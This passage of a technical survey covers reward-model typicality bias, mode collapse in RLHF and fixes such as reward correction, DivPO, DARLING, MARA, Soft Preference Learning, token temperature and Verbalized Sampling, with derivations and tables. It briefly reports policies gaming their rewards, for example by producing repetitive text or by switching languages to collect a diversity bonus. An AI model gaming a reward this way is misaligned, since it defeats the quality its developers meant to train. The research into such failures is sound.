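| 0.00285 (exact) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.0057 (twice the true value) | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| 0.57 (the per-token figure, used by mistake) | −4.7 | −55.7 |

A negative exponent makes the policy favor the least likely text, which is mostly gibberish. Researchers can avoid this by subtracting 0.57 times the per-token average, which cancels the bias at any length. Subtracting 0.00285 times the total would favor long answers if the bias follows the average.

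Even a smaller overestimate can make garbled text much more likely. Suppose the reference policy spreads 99% of its probability evenly over 100 sensible answers and 1% evenly over a million garbled ones. If the reward model scored them all equally, an exponent of 0.72 would raise the garbled share from 1% to about a third. At β = 0.01, scoring the sensible answers only 0.1 higher would prevent this, but reward models are least reliable on text far from their training data.

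Subtraction also removes any real quality that correlates with likelihood. If α̂ includes labelers' reasonable preference for clarity, as the HelpSteer estimate may, a clear explanation could score the same as a muddled one.

In principle, developers could also correct for the bias while training on preferences. *BA-DPO* (2026) adds a term for each evaluator's bias to DPO's formula and proves that the term passes through the derivation unchanged, because it is added to the reward. A term for log-likelihood would too. But if all labelers share the same typicality bias, researchers can't estimate its size from the labelers' choices alone, because a policy that has learned the bias fits those choices exactly as well as one that leaves it to the separate term. They would still need independent ratings of quality.

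### Has anyone tried it?

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment in which they estimated a reward model's α, subtracted the matching log-likelihood term and trained a policy on the resulting reward. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the formula for the biased reward, developed a prompting method instead.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) added a likelihood term to the reward instead of subtracting one. It trained a policy on instructions with automatically checkable constraints. Responses that earned a positive reward from the checker also received a bonus that grew with their average log-likelihood per token under the reference policy. The average log-likelihood rose from −1.50 to −0.68, while a score for response quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens on average and became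 repetitive, since repeated text is easy to predict. The share of two-token sequences that were unique fell from 0.713 to 0.177.

Subtracting a typicality term from the reward adds an incentive to write unlikely text. The policy could exploit this incentive just as easily, for example by inserting odd words, if the term is too large for the reward model and the KL penalty to counteract.

GRPO-Unlikeliness comes closer to subtraction. It gives less likely responses a higher reward, but doesn't estimate any bias. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared it with standard GRPO on Llama 3.1 8B. It raised the number of answers with distinct meanings on NoveltyBench, a test of variety, from 2.08 to 3.53. It lowered the win rate on AlpacaEval, where a model judge compares answers to general requests, from 48.7% to 45.6%, but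 improved the creative writing score on another benchmark.

*RLPR* (2025) subtracts a probability from a reward, but not to correct for typicality. Its reward is the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer after reasoning, minus the probability it assigns without reasoning. The researchers found that this subtraction stabilized training. A correction for typicality would have to differ between responses, but RLPR subtracts the same amount for every response to a given prompt, so the subtraction can't change which response scores higher, except through a step that cuts off negative values.

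### Removing a direction from the reward model

More general debiasing methods don't need a formula for the bias. Fein and colleagues use the reward model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes a score. They collect examples with and without an unwanted feature, such as wordiness, and average the activations of each group. The difference between the averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction p. They then remove the part of each activation h that lies along it:

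h_new = h − (p · h) p

If a wordy answer has a value of 3 along this direction and a concise one has a value of 1, both become 0. The final score then can't depend on wordiness through this direction, though it still could through others.

The method worked fairly well for length, position and expressions of uncertainty. For an older reward model that favored long answers, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.611 to 0.067. Among 64 answers to the same prompt, a comparison closer to what matters in RLHF, the average strength of this correlation across five reward models fell from 0.10 to 0.04. After the correction for uncertainty, the models penalized hedged answers less. The correction for position significantly reduced the preference for answers in a certain place in a list in three of the five models.

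All three corrections combined lowered general accuracy only slightly, from an average of 70.1% to 69.3% on the benchmark RewardBench 2. But removing a direction can also remove useful information. In a test of whether reward models preferred confident wording for correct answers, the full correction raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model and lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. For the second model, applying half the correction left the correlation almost unchanged.

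Fein and colleagues found that all five reward models were sensitive to particular models' styles, but they don't expect the method to correct this. They write that the signal is "entangled with content" and can come from several sources that vary with the prompt, so a simple linear correction "cannot work". When they tried the method on a similarly complex bias, agreement with the user, they couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects, such as less agreement with correct ones.

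General typicality differs from model style because it includes what all language models find likely. To find a direction for it, researchers would need responses that differ in likelihood but not in quality. Nik Khah and Bahreini had trouble producing such stories, which suggests that the direction would probably also capture clarity or coherence.

### Retraining on altered pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues changed the training data instead. They took preference pairs in which neither response showed an unwanted feature and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add it. They left the preferred response unchanged, so that the reward models would learn to associate the feature with worse answers. They then fine-tuned the reward models on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena.

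Average miscalibration, the rate at which the models disagreed with the human majority, fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average absolute skew difference, which compares how often models and people choose the version with the feature, fell from 20.5% to 10.0%. Scores on RewardBench, an earlier version of the same benchmark, barely changed.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
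|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Agreement with the user | +3.8 |
| Lists and headings | +4.7 |

The last two got worse because the models had not favored these features more than people did, and training on the new pairs made them favor the features too little. The method always puts the feature in the losing response, so it penalizes the feature even when there is no bias to correct.

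This design would be risky for typicality because the reward model could learn to prefer strange text if the altered response were always the more typical one. In a safer set of pairs, typical and unusual versions of equal quality would win equally often. The method also doesn't target general typicality, and two of its corrections may affect it in opposite ways. Penalizing vagueness probably discourages some predictable text, while penalizing jargon favors more common words.

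Newer debiasing methods mostly refine these two approaches. *RewardExplainer* (2026) also rewrites rejected responses, but uses a judge model to check that the preferred response is still better and that only the rewritten one shows the bias. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) keeps the existing pairs and changes how much each one counts in training. *SteerRM* (2026) suppresses features inside the reward model that respond to formatting. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects for surface features such as length, paragraph breaks and exclamation marks. Their experiments cover formatting and other specific biases, not a general preference for likely text.

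### Choosing rare answers as good examples

Developers can also leave the bias in the reward and add pressure in the other direction. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, did this by changing which pairs DPO learns from. Ordinarily, the highest-scoring response in a pool becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring one becomes the rejected one. Their method, DivPO, uses a different rule:

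- **Preferred response:** the rarest one among those whose scores are close to the highest.
- **Rejected response:** the most common one among those whose scores are close to the lowest.

The setting ρ defines "close" as a percentage of the range of scores. One measure of rarity is −log π(y | x), so the rule can directly favor unlikely text, but only among responses that score well.

This can offset a typicality bias without an estimate of α. Suppose scores in a pool run from 0 to 2 and ρ is 30%, so any response scoring at least 1.4 can be the preferred one. An excellent but unusual answer that scores 1.7 instead of 2 because of the bias still qualifies, and its rarity then counts in its favor. With ρ at 10%, the cutoff would be 1.8 and the bias would exclude it.

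In one test, Llama 3.1 8B invented people with a first name, a birthplace and a job. The original model named more than 10% of them Astrid. Every answer in the right format earned the same reward, so rarity alone decided between valid answers. After DPO with fresh samples throughout training, unique names, places and jobs made up 8.5% of the valid answers on average. With DivPO, the figure was 54.1%. The difference is 45.6 percentage points, or more than a sixfold increase, though the paper calls it a 45.6% improvement. A reward model gave both sets of answers about the same score.

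For lists of five words that could appear in a story, DivPO with ρ at 30% produced 74.6% more variety than DPO, with a 6.4% lower average reward. The gain was smaller when the original Llama model turned these lists into one-paragraph stories. Stories from the DivPO lists contained about 15% more unique words than those from the DPO lists and scored about 2% lower. The same reward model, ArmoRM, was used to choose the training pairs for these lists and to measure the quality of the results. If ArmoRM favors typical text, that bias accounts for part of the apparent loss of quality.

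### Multiplying quality by difference

Li and colleagues built variety into the reward for reinforcement learning. Their method, DARLING, generates several responses to each prompt, and a trained classifier decides which ones mean the same thing. Each response's reward is

r(x, yᵢ) × Norm(Div(yᵢ))

where Div is the fraction of the other responses that differ from it in meaning, and Norm keeps the result between 0 and 1. If two of four jokes use the same pun, each of those two has a diversity of 2/3 and the other two have a diversity of 1. A repeated joke with a quality score of 0.9 then earns 0.6, less than a unique joke that scores 0.7.

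The diversity factor weakens as answers become more evenly spread, so it doesn't depend on why one answer is too common. Suppose the reference policy presents one idea 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, both have a true utility of 1, and α = β = 0.1. The table shows where training with a KL penalty would settle.

| Reward | Share of the more common idea |
|---|---|
| True utility | 80% |
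| True utility plus typicality bias | 94% |
| True utility, multiplied by diversity | 56% |
| True utility plus typicality bias, multiplied by diversity | 59% |

Typicality bias raises the common idea's share by 14 points without the diversity factor and by 3 points with it. The diversity factor also moves that share well away from the reference policy's 80%, which subtracting an exact α̂ would preserve. This shift is an improvement only if users prefer equal variety to the original proportions.

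The table below gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. Model judges made the comparisons of quality.

| Training | Distinct answers | AlpacaEval win rate | Creative writing win rate | Hard prompts win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.28 | 31.9% | 7.1% | 6.4% |
| GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% | 61.1% | 33.9% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% | 68.8% | 31.1% |

Quality was lower here only on hard prompts, and the margins of error overlap. But DARLING also omits a step in which GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. Without this step, ordinary GRPO reached 52.6% on AlpacaEval and 68.1% on creative writing, so much of DARLING's advantage in quality comes from this change. GRPO without the step still produced only 2.28 distinct answers, so the change doesn't explain most of DARLING's advantage in variety.

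Li and colleagues explain that dividing by the standard deviation magnifies noise when a prompt's responses have similar rewards. The division would magnify a typicality bias in the same way, because the bias may account for much of the difference in reward among equally good answers.

Multiplication can favor the less diverse response when scores are negative, which can happen because a Bradley-Terry reward has an arbitrary zero point. A response with a score of −1 and a diversity of 2/3 gets −0.67, which is better than the −1 for an equally bad response that is unique. Adding normalized quality and diversity scores avoids this problem and worked almost as well in the researchers' test, with 5.23 distinct answers and an AlpacaEval win rate of 53.2%.

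The measure of diversity matters more. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual four-word sequences instead of different meanings, the number of distinct answers was only 3.59. On math problems, the policy often earned this reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was, and its single-attempt accuracy was slightly lower than GRPO's.

### Rewarding difference only above a quality threshold

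*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) presents a later method, MoDA, that tries to prevent such tricks. Six copies of each prompt carry different instructions, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6", and the model writes one response to each. The reward for a response is

λ_q × quality + λ_d × g × d + penalties

Here d is the distance in meaning between the response and the most similar of the other five, and λ_q and λ_d are fixed weights. The gate g is 1 if the response's score reaches a threshold based on the original model's answers to that prompt, and 0 otherwise. The penalties discourage excessive length, the wrong language and formatting errors.

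The quality term levels off well above the threshold, so a typicality bonus makes little difference between two very good answers, and the diversity term still favors the more distinctive one. The bias can do more harm near the threshold, where it could keep an unusual answer from getting any credit for being different.

On open-ended requests, Qwen3-8B without written reasoning improved from 0.132 to 0.482 on a measure of variety in meaning, compared with 0.274 for DivPO. Its average accuracy on seven general benchmarks rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. The role instructions account for part of the variety, but the trained model's responses were still 77% more varied than those of the original model with the same instructions.

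Quality did fall in some settings. With written reasoning, variety on NoveltyBench rose from 0.258 to 0.800, but the quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39. Rewarding diversity alone produced the most varied answers of any version of the method, but accuracy collapsed when the model used the role instructions.

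## Can a different regularizer offset the bias?

A typicality bias in the reward and the KL penalty both push the policy toward text that is likely under the reference policy. Developers who can't correct the reward could make the penalty push less in that direction, or replace it with a regularizer that doesn't. Researchers have proposed several regularizers that might work, but designed most of them to address other causes of mode collapse.

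### Separate weights for variety and likelihood

Suppose the entropy bonus in the KL penalty keeps the weight β, but the reference-likelihood term gets its own coefficient, c:

E[r(x, y)] + β H(π) + c E[log π_ref(y | x)]

If the reward is r_true + α log π_ref, the two log-likelihood terms add up to (α + c) log π_ref. Any objective of the form E[s] + β H(π) reaches its maximum at π ∝ exp(s/β), so the best policy is

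π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^((α + c)/β) × exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

Ordinary RLHF sets c = β, which makes the sharpening exponent 1 + α/β. Setting c = β − α returns the exponent to 1 and gives the same policy as an unbiased reward. This is equivalent to subtracting α log π_ref from the reward, so it requires the same estimate of α.

When α equals β, c is zero, so the regularizer is only an entropy bonus and only the reward's own bias can keep the policy close to ordinary text. When α exceeds β, c is negative and the regularizer rewards unlikely text. If α is the HelpSteer figure of 0.00285 per nat for 200-token answers, c is about 0.097 at β = 0.1, 0.007 at β = 0.01 and −0.002 at β = 0.001.

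The derivation assumes that the reward falls by α for every nat of lost likelihood, even for gibberish, but real reward models sometimes score gibberish highly. Suppose α and β are both 0.1, and a garbled string is 1,000 nats less likely than an ordinary answer but gets the same score. The ordinary KL penalty would lower the string's value by 100 points relative to the ordinary answer. With c = 0, its low likelihood would not lower its value at all.

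A safer option keeps the likelihood term at β and adds an extra entropy bonus, η H(π). GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for this combination, and with a biased reward it becomes

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^((α + β)/(β + η)) × exp(r_true(x, y)/(β + η))

Setting η = α restores an exponent of 1, but it also reduces the reward's weight to what it would be under a KL penalty of α + β.

The extra entropy bonus does tolerate errors in α̂ better. The table assumes a true α of 0.00285 and β = 0.01.

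| Estimate α̂ | Exponent with c = β − α̂ | Exponent with η = α̂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| 0.00285 (exact) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.0057 (twice the true value) | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 0.57 (the per-token figure, used by mistake) | −55.7 | 0.02 |

An exponent of 0.02 would still ruin the policy by leaving it with almost no preference for readable text, but an entropy bonus can never make the exponent negative.

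### Soft Preference Learning

Slocum and colleagues tested a larger entropy coefficient in Soft Preference Learning (SPL). They call the ratio of the entropy coefficient to the reference coefficient the "global temperature" because it flattens the distribution over whole responses. At a global temperature of 1, SPL is the same as DPO or standard RLHF. Offsetting a typicality bias would require a global temperature of 1 + α/β, which is the sharpening exponent.

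Their concern was not typical text but majority opinions, which a small β exaggerates. A larger entropy coefficient reduces this exaggeration.

SPL needs no separate reward model. Like DPO, it learns from pairs in which people preferred response y to response y′, by maximizing the average of

log σ[(β + η) log(π(y | x)/π(y′ | x)) − β log(π_ref(y | x)/π_ref(y′ | x))]

where σ is the logistic function. DPO is the case η = 0.

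In the first experiment, the researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF with β = 0.1 and global temperatures from 1 to 11. They sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and compared three measures of diversity with three measures of quality. In all nine combinations, SPL offered a better tradeoff than DPO with a higher token-level temperature. At a global temperature of 2, SPL's stories about a doctor and a relative had more varied names and family relationships than DPO's, and far fewer non-words than DPO produced at a token temperature of 1.4. Quality eventually fell as the global temperature rose, but most of the output never became nonsense.

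In the second experiment, the researchers trained another Mistral model on UltraFeedback and gave it up to 128 attempts at each math problem. DPO did best on easy and medium problems, where concentrating on the most likely approach helps. On the hardest grade-school problems, SPL at a global temperature of 1.2 beat DPO by 10% with 128 attempts, and needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result. On multiple-choice questions, SPL models were also less overconfident than the DPO model, with similar accuracy.

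These gains probably have little to do with typicality bias. Chen and colleagues found at most a slight preference for likelier wording in HH-RLHF. For 200-token answers at β = 0.1, offsetting the bias estimated from HelpSteer would take a global temperature of only 1.03. Even 1.2 is well above that, so SPL mostly counteracts the small β.

### Matching the reward model's preferences

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* removes the reference term altogether. Its goal is a policy that gives each response the share implied by the reward model, π = exp(r)/Z. To find a suitable regularizer R(π), the researchers start from the condition for the best policy, which is that the quantity

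r + R(π) + π R′(π)

has the same value for every response. Substituting r = log π + log Z turns this into a differential equation:

d/dπ [π R(π)] = constant − log π

Its solution is R(π) = −log π, plus terms that don't affect the optimum. The average of −log π is the entropy, so the objective is E[r] + H(π). In the notation above, the entropy coefficient is 1 and c is 0.

With a biased reward, the optimum is proportional to π_ref^α × exp(r_true), so the bias remains but training doesn't magnify it. For two 200-token answers that differ by 0.6 in average log-likelihood per token, the HelpSteer bias multiplies the odds of the more typical one by about 1.4, compared with about 30 under a KL penalty with β = 0.1. Odds of 1.4 to 1 correspond to 58%, which is how often labelers with this bias would choose the more typical of two equally good answers.

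The researchers trained Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B with a learned reward model and a version of this regularizer that applies only to text resembling natural language. Compared with standard RLHF, the KL divergence between the policy and the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. This measure uses the reward model's preferences as the correct answer, so a policy that faithfully reproduces a typicality bias in them scores well.

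The method also depends on the scale of the reward. If a developer divides all scores by ten and uses an entropy coefficient of 1, quality has almost no effect on what the policy generates.

### Equal probability for every good answer

GX-Chen and colleagues keep the KL penalty but change the reward to cancel its effect on good answers. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), works on each batch of sampled responses:

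1. Choose a threshold τ and find the responses that score at least τ.
2. Among them, take the response with the highest reference probability as the anchor, z.
3. Replace the reward of each response y that reached the threshold with r(z) + β[log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)].
4. Leave the other rewards unchanged and update the policy as usual.

The less likely a good response is, the larger its bonus. Putting the new reward into the formula for the best policy gives

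π_ref(y) × exp(r_new(y)/β) = π_ref(z) × exp(r(z)/β)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on y, so all responses above the threshold become equally likely. The changes in reward can be small. If three answers have reference probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, each has a reward of 1, and β = 0.1, then changing the rewards to 1, 1.05 and 1.09 gives each answer a third of the probability.

MARA discards the original reward, including any typicality bonus, of every good response except the anchor, so no one has to estimate α. But the bias still affects which responses reach the threshold. Suppose α = 0.1 and the three answers are equally good. If the first scores 1, the second scores 0.95 and the third 0.91.

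| Threshold | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (all three pass) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.92 (first two pass) | 46% | 46% | 7% |
| 0.97 (only the first passes) | 66% | 24% | 11% |

In the middle row, the third answer does worse than it would without MARA, because a slightly more typical answer gets a bonus and it doesn't. A low threshold avoids this but treats mediocre answers the same as excellent ones.

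MARA also removes the KL penalty's limit on any text that scores above the threshold, including text that the reward model overrates. In the earlier example, a worthless answer had a reference probability of 0.1% and a score 1 point too high. A penalty of β = 0.27 held its share to 3.9%, but MARA raises it to a third if all three answers pass the threshold. At β = 0.1, the worthless answer would get 96% without MARA. MARA lowers that to a third because it ignores how far a score exceeds the threshold.

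When the task was to produce either 1 or 2, many MARA runs produced both about equally often. The test on real chatbot requests is more relevant because it used a learned reward model. A second reward model, not used in training, also scored answers to creative questions.

| Training | Training reward | Second reward model | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 |
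| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The forward-KL version leads RLOO on the last two measures by about two standard errors, while the reverse-KL version's lead is within the margin of error. Neither version improved on RLOO in variety of meaning, measured with text embeddings. MARA appears to help somewhat without lowering quality, but the gain falls far short of the even spread the theory predicts. Each batch contains only responses the policy already produces, so a good answer the policy never samples gets no bonus.

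### Other divergences

Replacing the reverse KL penalty with a forward KL penalty softens a typicality bias but doesn't cancel it. With the biased reward, the best policy is

π(y | x) = β π_ref(y | x) / [Λ − r_true(x, y) − α log π_ref(y | x)]

A likelier answer has both a larger numerator and a smaller denominator, so it gains twice. For three equally good answers with reference probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and α = 0.1, the shares are:

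| β | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66%, 24%, 11% | 65%, 23%, 12% |
| 0.01 | 99.6%, 0.4%, under 0.01% | 93%, 5%, 2% |

The forward penalty makes a difference mainly when β is small, and even then the typical answer gets far more than its original 50%.

*The Choice of Divergence* uses the forward KL differently. Before training, the initial model tries each problem several times. On problems it solves almost every time, training only keeps the policy close to the initial model's stored answers, using either the forward KL or the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL. On harder problems, training uses the reward with no divergence term. The researchers compare the training on easier problems to rehearsing old material.

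On math and database queries, this method beat GRPO both on the first attempt and over many attempts. Models trained with a reverse KL penalty, or with no penalty, could still solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. All these tasks have checkable answers, so the results don't directly show how the method would work with a learned reward model. If that model were biased, the method would avoid the bias on easy prompts, where it ignores the reward, but do nothing to counter it on hard ones. It would also need a way to decide when a request for a story or a gift suggestion counts as solved.

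*Beyond Mode Collapse* uses a target distribution that gives better answers more probability and every sampled answer at least some. On optimization problems such as route planning, solution quality rose from 40.1% to 43.9% of the best known level, and math results improved by 2.0%. A program checked these answers too. Because the target depends on the reward, a typicality bonus in the reward would give typical answers more probability.

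Later results cast doubt on how long a different divergence can preserve variety. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) found that accuracy on math problems eventually collapsed during long GRPO training with either a KL or a Jensen-Shannon penalty. They prove that under either penalty, the best policy puts nearly all its probability on one strategy if that strategy's reward advantage is large enough relative to β. If the reward includes α log π_ref, a typical strategy could have such an advantage without being any better than the others.

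### Dividing the reward by frequency

Sinha and colleagues remove the advantage of common outcomes by sampling a group of responses and dividing each reward by the share of the group that reached the same final outcome. If 12 of 16 responses give answer A and 4 give answer B, with a reward of 1 for each, A's reward becomes 1.33 and B's becomes 4. Without a KL penalty, the outcome probabilities settle in proportion to the original rewards.

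Under this rule, a typicality bias adds to an outcome's share instead of multiplying it. Suppose one idea has a reference probability of 80% and another 20%, both have a true utility of 1, and α = 0.1. The biased rewards are 0.98 and 0.84, so the ideas get shares of 54% and 46%. Standard RLHF with β = 0.1 would give 94% and 6%. But the result depends on where the reward's zero point is set, which is arbitrary. If both true utilities were 0.2, the rewards would be 0.18 and 0.04, and the more typical idea would get 82%.

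For open-ended writing, the method reduces to ordinary GRPO if all 16 stories in a group differ. Each story then has the same frequency, so the method multiplies every reward by the same number, and GRPO removes that factor when it rescales the rewards within the group. To have any effect, the method would need a classifier that detects when two stories share an idea.

The method's large gains on reasoning problems come from tasks with checkable answers and a limited set of valid outcomes. The gains also depend on the settings. In causal inference, recovery ranged from 18% to 44% across 15 combinations of group size and a limit on how much to boost rare outcomes, and the paper reports the best result, 44%. Raising the group size from 16 to 32 at the same limit lowered recovery to 26%.

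Frequency scaling and MARA have both improved molecule design, where software scores each candidate. On one task, frequency scaling increased the number of high-scoring molecules from 418 to 1,580, and MARA increased it from 1,614 to 1,796. These gains aren't comparable because the baselines differ almost fourfold, even though both papers use the same name for the baseline method and the same score threshold.

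### Lowering or dropping the KL penalty

The simplest change is to reduce β or remove the penalty. This weakens or removes the penalty's pull toward the reference policy, but the reward still favors typical text. It also takes away some or all of the entropy bonus that could keep the policy producing several different answers.

A small β can also cause collapse when a network can't represent the ideal distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes this for tasks where answers are either valid or invalid. Suppose training can reach only two policies. The varied one gives valid answers 98% of the time and is 1 nat from the reference policy. The narrow one always gives a valid answer but is 5 nats away. The objective is 0.98 − β for the first and 1 − 5β for the second, so the narrow policy scores higher whenever β is below 0.005. The paper presents the general effect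 as a qualitative prediction.

Weakening the penalty also reduces protection against errors in the reward. *SAGE* (2026) reviews attempts to remove the penalty, reduce it gradually or replace the reverse KL when training on problems with checkable answers. It concludes that these changes can help models solve more problems over many attempts, but often lead to reward hacking or lower accuracy on the first attempt. The danger should be greater with a learned reward model.

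*SAGE* therefore keeps the penalty and reshapes the reference distribution, using signals such as the model's uncertainty while it reasons. In principle, the same idea could offset a typicality bias. Replacing π_ref in the penalty with a flattened version, proportional to π_ref^(1 − α/β), is equivalent to setting c = β − α.

### Choosing between the options

The table shows each option applied to three answers with reference probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, with α = β = 0.1 unless the option changes a coefficient. With an unbiased reward and a KL penalty, the third answer would get 20% of the probability if all three were equally good, and 40% if it were better by 0.1.

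| Option | Third answer, equally good | Third answer, better by 0.1 | Must know | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard KL penalty | 11% | 24% | Nothing | Sharpening |
| c = β − α | 20% | 40% | α | Gibberish that the reward model overrates |
| Extra entropy bonus α | 20% | 29% | α | Less influence for true quality |
| Preference matching | 32% | 34% | Scale of the reward | Unreadable text without a language restriction |
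| MARA, all three pass | 33% | 33% | A threshold for good answers | Equal treatment of overrated text |
| Forward KL penalty | 12% | 24% | Nothing | Most of the bias remains |
| Frequency scaling, base utility of 1 | 32% | 34% | Outcome groups and a zero point | Unstable estimates for rare outcomes |
| β close to 0 | 0% | 100% | Nothing | Collapse and reward hacking |

Only the first two corrections restore the reference policy's proportions among equally good answers. Preference matching, MARA and frequency scaling move these answers toward equal shares, whether or not the reward is biased. That may be an improvement for gift suggestions, but it could replace the original distortion with a new one in a model that is supposed to reflect how often people hold different views.

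None of these studies measured the typicality bias of its reward model or preference data, so we can't tell from their results how much of the added variety came from offsetting that bias. If the HelpSteer estimate is roughly right, a small correction would be enough. For 200-token answers at β = 0.01, it would be an extra entropy bonus with a coefficient of about 0.003.

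## Can variety be recovered when the model is sampled?

People who use a finished model can't change the reward or regularizer it was trained with, but they can change how they sample from it, usually by setting the temperature, T. At each step, the sampler raises the probability of every possible next token to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Temperatures above 1 shift probability from likely tokens to unlikely ones, and temperatures below 1 do the reverse.

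Since the sharpening exponent γ acts like a low temperature on whole responses, a high temperature on whole responses reverses it exactly. Raising the biased optimum to the power 1/γ gives

π*(y | x)^(1/γ) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r_true(x, y)/(α + β))

because βγ = α + β. Equally good answers return to their odds under the reference policy, but the stronger effective penalty of α + β remains.

This correction also reduces the advantage of answers that are actually better. Suppose α = β = 0.1, and two answers are equally likely under the reference policy but differ by 0.5 in true utility. The biased policy gives the better answer 148 times as often as the worse one, but only 12 times as often after the correction.

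If the HelpSteer estimate is right, the temperature would be at most about 1.3 for 200-token answers at the usual values of β.

### Why ordinary temperature falls short

Ordinary temperature works on one token at a time, so it only approximates this correction. In the earlier coffee example, an exponent of 2 raises the share of the single "Why" joke from 50% to 99%, leaving 1% for the 100 "My" jokes. A whole-response temperature of 2 would return the "Why" joke to 50%, but a token temperature of 2 lowers it only to 91%. No finite token temperature could restore the even split, because "Why" would remain more likely than "My" as the first word.

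The difference comes from rescaling. With a token temperature of T, the probability of a response becomes

π(y | x)^(1/T) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × Z₃ × …)

where each Z is the constant that makes the next-token probabilities add up to one at that step. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that this matches the whole-response version only if the product of these constants is the same for every response. In the example, the product is ten times as large for the "My" jokes, which keeps them rare. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call the belief that the two methods are equivalent "a common misconception".

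Sampling at a whole-response temperature is possible but harder because, as Tomihari and Sato point out, choosing the next token correctly requires information about everything that could follow it. *Power-SMC* (2026) addresses this by drawing tokens from a simpler distribution and reweighting the partial responses as they grow. It is designed to sharpen a model's distribution to improve reasoning, whereas reversing a typicality bias requires flattening the distribution.

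A high token temperature also introduces errors. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 14 language models in *Sampling More, Getting Less* and found that next-token distributions tend to have a few very likely tokens followed by a long tail. The tail contains many good alternatives mixed with tokens that lead to nonsense, and raising the temperature makes both more likely.

These losses compound over a response. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a limit for an idealized model that always ranks valid tokens above invalid ones and whose token probabilities fall by a constant factor with each rank. If nearly all responses must be valid, each position with a choice of valid tokens at least halves the share of valid responses that the model effectively covers. With ten such positions, the model would effectively cover at most about a thousandth of valid responses.

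One test on real models used a judge model to identify which tokens could lead to a valid response, and allowed only those tokens in the first two steps. Semantic diversity reached 0.40, compared with 0.25 for unfiltered sampling at the best temperature that kept at least 80% of responses valid, and 0.33 for the best common filter, which keeps a fixed number of top-ranked tokens. The scores varied widely, but they suggest that good alternatives remain in the model and that ordinary sampling seldom finds them.

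### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues change the prompt rather than the sampler. With their method, Verbalized Sampling (VS), the user asks, for example, for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities instead of a single joke. A user who needs only one answer can then draw one from the list, uniformly at random or in proportion to the stated probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues argue that different prompts collapse to different modes, or most likely outputs. If a user requests one joke, the mode is the most typical joke. If the user requests a list, the mode is a list of related jokes. Zhang and colleagues argue that if the user requests jokes with probabilities, the mode is a distribution that can approximate what the base model learned in pretraining. They write in the abstract of the ICML version that VS "relieves the pressure to produce a single 'typical'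 answer".

Part of this follows from the formula for the biased optimum. If the response is a list, the exponent γ applies to the probability of the whole list, and a typical list of five jokes contains five different ones. But the formula doesn't imply that the most typical list represents the base model's distribution of jokes, or that the stated probabilities are accurate; both are assumptions about what the model has learned.

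The best direct evidence concerns US states. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for state names with probabilities and averaged ten trials. The average probabilities were close to the states' frequencies in RedPajama, a public collection of pretraining text, with a KL divergence of 0.12. Jokes and stories are a harder case because they have no short list of possible answers to count.

### What Verbalized Sampling achieved

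For their main tests, Zhang and colleagues chose 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes. They collected 30 responses to each prompt, and the list methods produced five at a time. They scored variety automatically by subtracting the average similarity between the responses' embeddings from one and multiplying the result by 100. People also rated pairs of responses from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

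| Task | Measure | One answer at a time | Plain list | VS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | Automatic score | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | Automatic score | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | Automatic score | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems | Human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | Human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | Human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

VS scored 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as direct prompting on the automatic measure of diversity. The paper also reports that VS improved human evaluation scores, which rate diversity rather than quality, by 25.7%. That figure fits only the poems, as the scores rose by about 12% for stories and 64% for jokes.

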